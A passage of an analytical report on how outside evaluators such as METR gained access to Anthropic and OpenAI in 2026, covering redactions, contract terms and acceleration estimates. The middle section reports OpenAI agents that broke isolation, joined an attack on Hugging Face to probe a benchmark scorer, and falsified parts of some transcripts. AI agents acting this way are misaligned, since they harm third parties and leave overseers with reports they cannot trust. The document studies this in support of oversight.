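METR wanted to maintain good relations, which made it slower to object to redactions and led it to leave out some unflattering claims. It offered the silent exit partly for the same reason. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

Avoiding comparisons may be the most damaging of these concessions, because it weakens the competitive pressure to disclose that drives unravelling. If an evaluator blurs the differences between companies, the one with the best monitoring gets little credit for it, and the one with the worst has less reason to improve. Each company can also more easily tolerate a joint conclusion about all four. But ranking the companies by what they had volunteered could have punished the most open one.

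METR was open about these pressures, which makes its account more believable, but readers can't tell from the account how large the effect was. METR didn't list the claims it left out, which would have defeated the purpose of leaving them out, and people don't always notice when a relationship affects their judgement. There was also no second evaluator with the same evidence and less need of the companies' goodwill to compare METR with.

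METR hoped that future assessments would have clearer standards for what a company must disclose to the assessor and the public, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The new publication terms had not become standard by June, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under an ordinary non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff to publish its post. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the staff would check for confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. Lawyers would need to look for trade secrets, but it is less clear why communications staff had to review the post.

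The pilot made the June evaluation easier in one respect, because OpenAI could update its answers on key claims from the questionnaire it had completed for the Frontier Risk Report. An evaluator that returns to the same company can ask what has changed since last time, which is less work for both sides and makes changes in the company's answers easier to spot.

### A review based on one document

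Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less to work with for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They reviewed the section for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of the August 2026 report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. It appeared on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). The reviewers had started under the older terms and did not have this access.

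Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after feedback from Anthropic, mostly to clarify the wording, and none altered its conclusions. The lack of redactions is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a more intrusive review, because an evaluator that has only read a report has less confidential information to reveal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more non-public data, and in November Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

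A careful reader can find many flaws in an argument from the text alone, such as a survey that is too small or a conclusion that doesn't follow. But the section that Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed also contains claims that depend heavily on records they didn't have. One, listed on the contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is that the specific training processes behind its models were somewhat unlikely to have produced unknown, pervasive misalignment. In 2025, Anthropic was wrong about a detail of its own training until METR asked a follow-up question. A review based on the report alone would have had little chance of finding a similar mistake.

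In a heading apparently about this review, the newsletter writer thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR reached a similar verdict with much greater access when it examined another section of the same Anthropic report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Because the two sections deal with different dangers, comparing the reviews can't show how much the greater access contributed to the finding about the threshold.

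## Investigations carried out inside AI companies

METR did most of its earlier reviews by reading what a company sent it and asking questions. In the second half of 2026, it carried out two investigations with much better access. In one, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days to find out what a group of AI agents had done. In the other, METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company was improving its models. Anthropic had published its own estimates, so this investigation is the closest available test of whether an outsider can learn what a developer knows.

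### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent has to exploit a known software flaw. Hundreds of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation's narrow terms. OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigation covered seven specific questions. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's plans for preventing a repeat. METR took no payment, but it used about \$400,000 in free credits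 for running OpenAI's models.

The original plan was for a single two-day visit. In their first report, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, so OpenAI invited them back for another two days. They pointed out in their second report that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a broader set on a third visit. There they also learned that a label in the agents' messages, which they had taken to mean a phase of a joint project, was the name of an agent. OpenAI could have ended the investigation after the first two days, before the investigators discovered their mistake.

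OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Each transcript was extremely long, and each investigator would have had to read about 72 a day to finish them all during the six days on site. The investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

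Wijk and colleagues still learned that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The Decoder, summarising OpenAI's first account, had written that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the benchmark. These agents had already found a way to produce the required answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had got them.

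This explanation matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers better wouldn't have removed the motive. To reach it, the investigators needed both the transcripts, which showed what the agents believed about the scorer, and word from OpenAI that the belief was false, since the company had never built the check. OpenAI was still doing its own investigation, so it might have reached the same explanation without outside help.

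Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. The datasets also missed a small fraction of the agents' communication and activity. A developer could therefore give an evaluator every log it has and still unknowingly give an inaccurate account of what happened.

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased some of the others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. Readers can therefore trust the counts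 of agents and messages more than the report's emphasis.

Wijk and colleagues knew that their work might discourage other companies from calling in outsiders after a serious incident. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. The worry was reasonable, because a company can investigate an incident itself instead.

The investigators could say less about why OpenAI's models were willing to behave this way. Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the incident, METR called for companies to log such cases and investigate the worst in depth. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to ask what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. Wijk and colleagues could show how agents justified joining an attack they recognised was outside their assigned tasks. An investigator looking for the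 source of that willingness would probably start with the earlier incidents in training, but those were out of scope. The investigators also didn't see OpenAI's own report before it came out and had no mandate to check its claims.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly. METR studied how far this had gone at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. This was separate from METR's inquiry into the year's hacking incidents involving AI agents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

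METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a news summary. The staffing amounted to roughly 28 weeks of one person's work, compared with less than four working weeks on site at OpenAI. Anthropic, like OpenAI, paid METR nothing but let it use its models for free, mostly for analysing data.

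METR's report, available in German translation as uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, lists the data METR saw. Anthropic showed it measurements from different stages of training, the computing power that each used, and benchmark scores for internal models, along with its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work and its forecasts for future models. This is much closer to what the company's managers would use to answer the same question than anything in METR's earlier reviews.

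METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The most concrete evidence for this was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the score was rising before and after October 2025:

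$$\text{acceleration}=\frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year before October 2025}}.$$

It estimated the ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the score used to rise by 10 points a year, it would now be rising by 19. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. METR's alternative analyses gave results ranging from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier figures were too low, some of the apparent acceleration could be measurement error.

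The index may also measure the wrong thing. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveat that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it could exaggerate how much more useful the models have become. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later rate look fast. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, and that the index had sometimes understated growth in the models' practical effects.

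### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said this guess was substantially uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

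A simple example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that half the time a research project takes is spent waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the other half 12 times faster, the project takes

$$0.5+\frac{0.5}{12}\approx0.54$$

of the original time, which makes it only about 1.8 times faster. Real projects will differ, but staff could be right about their own productivity and METR could still be right that the company had roughly doubled its pace.

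Another reason for METR to be cautious about the polls was its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It cited this research in May when it criticised Anthropic's staff survey (METR, 2026). In the interviews, staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and less by doing whole projects on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

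### Why METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's

Anthropic had already reported some acceleration in the system cards it publishes with new models. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5x. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7x.

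| Source of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| METR, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
| METR, using other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 |

METR said its figure was higher than the one in the Haiku card because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports three recent ones, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. METR was estimating a trend over only about a year, so a few high scores at the end could noticeably raise the estimate.

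The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small, and 1.7 is well within METR's confidence interval. The unreleased models had a larger effect on how the result was interpreted. thezvi points out that someone using only public models could argue that there had been a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the underlying rate. He thinks the internal models' scores rule this out. Even a skilled outside researcher with only the public scores would have had trouble deciding between the two explanations.

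The higher figure shows that the access let METR use information that the public lacked. It doesn't mean that METR knew more than Anthropic, since all of these scores came from the company.

### Whether METR caught up with Anthropic

METR explains that it had not expected progress to accelerate markedly, because each further improvement tends to be harder and because progress depends on growth in computing power. After seeing the internal data, most of the METR staff on the project thought that the rate of progress had about doubled, though some disagreement remained within the team.

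In July Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's public statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to estimate the effect of coding agents. He calculated that the agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, under standard economic assumptions and assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed. A doubling of researchers' output also doesn't necessarily mean that the company's models improve twice as fast.

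Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators at OpenAI, had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, according to thezvi. thezvi was surprised that METR was surprised, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying publicly that AI was speeding up their research. But outsiders had good reason to discount these claims, because the companies benefit when people think their technology is powerful. Even if METR learned little that Anthropic hadn't already hinted at, it could now judge whether the hints were true.

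METR was less successful at finding out what might slow progress down. It saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of several possible bottlenecks changed more than once as it received more detailed information, and it said it wasn't confident in its latest view, which another month of work might have changed again. Its conclusions were still changing, so it probably hadn't caught up with Anthropic's researchers, although they were also very uncertain about how to combine the evidence.

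Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He also said that METR reached its conclusions with complete independence.

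McCandlish's agreement is encouraging but doesn't prove that METR was right. They used much of the same data, so an error in it could have misled both. METR had also read Anthropic's private estimates before finishing its own. A better test would be for the evaluator to record its estimate before seeing the developer's, then compare the two.

Anthropic also had little reason to resist this conclusion. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November. Investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called in September for the industry to slow down, and evidence of acceleration supports his case. METR's companion review is a better test of METR's independence, because it criticised what Anthropic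 had told the public.

### The early warning threshold

The companion review covered the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. METR had found the case in the February version inadequate. For the August review, METR could compare the public report with a private version and with the other internal data from the assessment.

Anthropic said in the public report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic had become less confident about this because models had started to score too high on its most concrete tests for the tests to show further improvement.

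*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in the private version of the report was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

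The central estimate was 1.97, so "less than two" was accurate. But a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3, and wouldn't have known that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. With uncertainty this large, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means almost nothing, yet describing the estimate as below two can make it sound reassuring. METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

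Some of the apparent disagreement could come from definitions. The 1.9 in METR's assessment compares Anthropic's present rate of progress with its past rate, while the public claim in August compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI. Suppose that progress has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, Anthropic would then be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate, so AI makes it

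$$\frac{2}{1.2}\approx1.7$$

times faster. On this reading, a company could double its rate of progress while AI made its research less than twice as fast. The old rate already included some help from AI, which would raise the figure. METR also knew more about Anthropic's data than this calculation does, and still thought that the public report understated the acceleration.

METR judged that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed low risk but had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the danger is high. But a company that places itself just below a threshold can delay whatever the threshold requires, so an evaluator should look especially closely at estimates that fall just short.

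Ajeya Cotra, who had helped to investigate OpenAI, wrote in a comment quoted by thezvi that, based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". This was her own interpretation of her colleagues' work, and METR's formal statement about the July models was more cautious.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted information and whether the findings depended significantly on it. METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

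METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. thezvi notes that the missing parts included the analysis of bottlenecks, which is particularly unfortunate because METR was so unsure about it. The redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates of acceleration.

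Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. In a statement in ETV Bharat, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially damaging and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

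The safety argument for the redactions is plausible. If METR had found a training technique that accounted for much of the acceleration, publishing it would probably have helped other companies copy it. But the redactions also protected Anthropic's commercial position, and readers can't tell which reason mattered more for a particular passage. METR saw the redacted material, so it was better able to judge whether the explanation was honest.

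METR may have learned nearly as much as Anthropic knew about its own acceleration, but the public knew far less than METR. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a bigger problem than if the evidence had clearly supported one conclusion, because competent evaluators might have disagreed about it and readers had to rely on METR's judgement. METR thought they had to do so far more than was ideal, given the importance of the questions.

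This was less of a problem in the OpenAI investigation, although OpenAI had a similar right to redact. The investigators could quote some of the agents' reasoning, count their messages and describe the main events without revealing much about how OpenAI trains its models. At Anthropic, the best evidence about what was speeding up research was also the most useful to a competitor. More access would have helped METR, but it would have helped METR's readers only if Anthropic had also agreed to publish more.

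A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without making the secrets public. It might give a different estimate or explain the acceleration differently, and readers would learn how much the conclusions depended on who analyzed the data. But the few people able to do the work might share METR's assumptions.

McCandlish also promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of how fast it was progressing, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. Readers could then compare Anthropic's interpretation of the data with METR's, though Anthropic had decided what METR could publish.

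## Contract terms on access, secrecy and publication

Anthropic could remove evidence from METR's November assessment because the terms of that work let it redact any non-public information. Those terms were separate from an agreement METR and Anthropic had reached in October, which allowed redaction on narrower grounds. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. These agreements followed promises that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

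A contract can change what an evaluator is able to find, what the search costs, and whether anyone outside hears about the result. For an evaluator that takes no payment and wants to warn the public about dangers, one condition covers all of these effects. It has a reason to investigate only if

$$q\,d\,r\,V \ge c,$$

where $q$ is the probability of a danger, $d$ the share of dangers its access lets it catch, $r$ the chance that it can report a danger it has found, $V$ the value it puts on reporting one, and $c$ the cost of looking. Take the 10% risk and the cost of 40 from the worked example, and suppose that the evaluator would catch every danger and values a published warning at 500. It will investigate only if $r$ is at least 0.8. If better access halves the cost, it will investigate as long as $r$ is at least 0.4.

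A developer can therefore offset the effect of a strict publication clause on the evaluator's motive by making the work easier, but the public still learns nothing from a finding that the developer blocks. The condition also leaves out the evaluator's gain from getting a developer to fix a danger privately, which may be reason enough to work under a contract with a low $r$.

### Who approves the report

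Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". Reuters reported on 13 October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position with some evaluators.

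Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. It had also said in September that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and that assessors should control their findings.

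Reuters' sources were anonymous, but the companies' replies are consistent with much of what the sources described. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI denied only that it wanted to approve whole reports, and a company can change a report substantially by redacting it. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that lets a developer stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

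An approval right does the most harm to important findings. A developer might approve nine reports out of ten and block the only one that describes a serious danger. An evaluator that looked at the overall record would estimate $r$ at 0.9, although it was close to zero for serious dangers. A right to comment before publication would deal with the risk that a new evaluator misreads internal data, and a right to redact would deal with the risk that it gives away a secret by accident. These are the usual reasons given for approval rights, and neither requires a veto over the conclusions.

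OpenAI's recent practice had been stricter than it described. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The two organisations could not independently disclose the redactions, though they expected more transparency in future. The work still had some value without full publication, because OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, although METR and Redwood had not verified the patches.

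### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced its agreement with METR and described three levels of access that it was developing for outside evaluators. Reuters summarised the terms.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrowly scoped investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can dispute the redactions in public |
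| Third | Close to that of an employee | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in the first tier. It had published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and was now reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

The chance of promotion gives a new evaluator a reason to do careful work, but also to avoid annoying Anthropic, which decides who is promoted. SecureBio might never feel this pressure, and Anthropic might reward harsh criticism. Outsiders would more easily believe this if Anthropic said in advance what earns a promotion. A record of keeping secrets and getting facts right would be a sensible test, because an evaluator can meet it while reaching unwelcome conclusions.

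METR was the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its employees got company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

The main gain for METR is that it no longer has to know what to ask for. When it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, it had to think of a question about training pressure before Anthropic looked for the answer. Someone who can browse internal systems may find a worrying record without having suspected that it existed. This raises $d$ and makes suspicions easier to follow up, since METR doesn't have to negotiate for each document.

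However, the work of reading everything increases. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people could not audit a frontier AI company and would spend most of their capacity keeping up with its internal documents. He thought Anthropic should add embedded evaluators as its models became more capable. Krell had no particular knowledge of the arrangement, but his concern is consistent with what happened at OpenAI, where three investigators had to hand much of their reading to unreliable AI agents.

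#### What stays off limits

METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. UA.News lists the same three categories as grounds for redacting METR's reports, so they may also limit what METR can publish.

Customer data is the easiest exclusion to justify. Customers haven't agreed to let METR read their conversations, and privacy law might prevent Anthropic from sharing them. But many people use the models in ways that nobody tests, and METR would have to rely on Anthropic's summaries to learn about those uses.

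Legal privilege generally protects what a company and its lawyers say to each other when it seeks legal advice. It doesn't usually make the underlying facts secret, so METR could still look at an incident's logs. But companies often bring in lawyers soon after something goes wrong, so the frankest internal account of a serious incident could end up in a privileged document. A company that wanted to hide its analysis would also have a reason to involve lawyers earlier.

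The architecture exclusion significantly limits what METR can verify. In its 2025 checklist, METR asked Anthropic about computation that would not appear in a model's written reasoning. The answer depends largely on the model's architecture, so METR may still have to take Anthropic's word for it, even with a researcher working in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic has a good commercial reason to keep its architecture secret, because a competitor could copy a better design. It could reduce the problem by letting one METR researcher check a few specific statements without taking notes away.

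#### Disputing a redaction

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions within narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

This gives Anthropic a reason to redact selectively, since each unnecessary redaction could lead to public criticism. It helps readers less than it seems to, because if METR said a passage contained no trade secret and Anthropic said it did, nobody else could check. An independent person allowed to read the passage could settle such disputes, but Reuters describes no such person in the agreement. METR also has to decide how often to complain about a company it works with every day.

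### What METR asked for

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed its own terms. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

A developer can delay a report until it has little effect, without refusing to allow its publication. The summary of the monitoring exercise at OpenAI appeared on 22 October, 72 days after the exercise ended. OpenAI had been expanding the monitoring system while the researchers tested it, so the public read about a system that had already changed. Some delay was reasonable, since publishing the flaws before OpenAI fixed them could have helped someone exploit them. A fixed deadline with a short extension for unpatched flaws would keep reports timely and give the developer time to fix the flaws.

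Readers need to know the limits on access to interpret a clean result. In the worked example, a system that passed an evaluation able to catch 30% of dangers still had about a 7% chance of being dangerous, compared with about 1% if the evaluation could catch 90%. Both evaluators could truthfully report finding no danger, and readers who didn't know what access each had couldn't tell the results apart.

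METR also said that outside researchers assessing an unreleased model would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). This includes the training code and the company's simulation tools. With these, an evaluator could change one part of the training and see whether a bad behaviour disappeared, which is impossible to do by reading logs.

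Others besides METR also asked for better terms. A public letter from evaluators in September, signed by more than 200 researchers including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 1 October Apollo Research published a post arguing that embedded evaluators need deep and persistent access (listed on the page for its *Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). A joint position helps small organisations because a developer can otherwise choose whichever one accepts the weakest terms.

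### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each cover a defined task. Transluce builds tools for studying AI behaviour, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes much of what OpenAI and Apollo published about the terms.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
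|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
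| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, tests and results | No results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Analysis of the models' internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model will not be enough to judge whether it is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals of its own. Access to reinforcement learning, the training in which a model makes many attempts at tasks and learns from the rewards, can be very useful. An evaluator who can compare checkpoints from this training and see which behaviour earned rewards may notice a model starting to deceive before it learns to hide this from tests. Apollo's agreement includes reasoning and rewards from training runs, evidence that most outside evaluators have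 never had.

Still, many researchers thought the agreements fell well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. If a model learned to misbehave in an earlier run, METR could miss the cause. thezvi adds that none of the four tasks checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

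A narrow scope can help the evaluator. Apollo's team has four months to examine four stated claims, which gives it a reasonable chance of reaching a useful conclusion about each. Six people free to look at anything might finish with loosely connected observations. But the developer knows where the problems are likely to be and the evaluator doesn't, so the developer can negotiate a scope that avoids them.

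OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo because sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It agreed not to hide data merely for being unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The same limit applies to redactions, although OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion. This limit is hard to enforce when the unfavourable data is also a trade secret. If a new training method made a model more deceptive, for example, OpenAI would have a genuine commercial reason to withhold the evidence Apollo needed.

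Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. These terms are better than those of the summer's monitoring exercise and close to what METR has at Anthropic.

OpenAI's defence is that nobody has agreed on standards for embedded evaluation. It told NPR that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). The agreements may well be a first step, and Transluce hopes for about eight more weeks with broader access in early 2027. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, was much more critical and pointed out that OpenAI had given each evaluator different terms. Different tasks need different access, but an evaluator can't tell whether it got worse terms because of its task or because it bargained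 badly.

### Observers and exclusive staff

Developers worry that evaluators will reveal their secrets to competitors. Reuters reported on 13 October that the measures under discussion included having company employees observe embedded teams at work, and preventing people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

OpenAI had already used close supervision in the summer, when it had someone accompany the METR and Redwood researchers on site and kept their OpenAI-issued devices on the premises. Company devices make it harder to copy files and barely affect what an evaluator can examine. But they also let the developer record everything the evaluator does on them, so the evaluator has to trust the developer not to study the evaluator's methods.

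Having one of the developer's employees observe the evaluator's work can make it harder to learn what the developer knows. The observer can see which records interest the evaluator, and the developer could then prepare its explanations before anyone asks. Employees are also unlikely to criticise their managers in front of a colleague. Some observers would help, though, because they could quickly explain an unfamiliar log. If observation is necessary, the developer could limit it to the use of its most sensitive systems and leave interviews private.

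The security argument for the ban on working at two developers is stronger, because people can't forget what they have read. A researcher who knows how Anthropic solved a training problem might give OpenAI a hint just by asking a well-informed question. But the ban also leaves researchers less skilled, because those who have seen monitoring at only one company may take its practices as normal, while experience at several would let them recognise when one is doing it badly.

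The ban would be especially hard on a small field. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). If it placed six people at each of the four companies in its Frontier Risk Report, about half its staff would each be tied to one developer. If the ban applied to whole organisations rather than individuals, METR could work inside only one company at a time. By DeAngelo's reasoning about financial auditors, it would then be less free to report bad news because it would depend more on that company.

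Evaluators can instead protect secrets with their own rules. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. When a developer gives it a non-public model, only the people evaluating that model can see its outputs, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename. METR checks the backgrounds of new staff and trains them with mock questioning. Developers have some reason to want more protection, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believed that they had reached nothing sensitive.

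If these rules let only six people see a developer's data, their colleagues can't check their interpretation or apply what they learned at another company. METR's policy also told staff not to make sweeping comparisons between developers outside official communications, even though comparisons are among the most useful things an experienced evaluator could offer. The policy warned that staff might accidentally reveal information by confirming that METR lacked access to something, since that rules out a possibility. Eight months later, METR asked for openness about access limits. The two positions are compatible, since a casual remark can expose a secret that an agreed statement would protect, but readers of METR's earlier work did not have such statements.

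### Why employees matter

Employees may know things that a company's records leave out, such as a failed test that nobody saved or a week when a monitoring system was switched off. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots." They can also explain what the records mean. The investigators at OpenAI misunderstood a label in the agents' messages until their third visit, and a short conversation with the right engineer might have corrected them on the first.

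Employees are also hard for a company to keep quiet if there are enough of them. Suppose that $n$ people know about a problem and each would mention it in a private interview with probability $p$. The chance that an evaluator who interviews all of them hears about it is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

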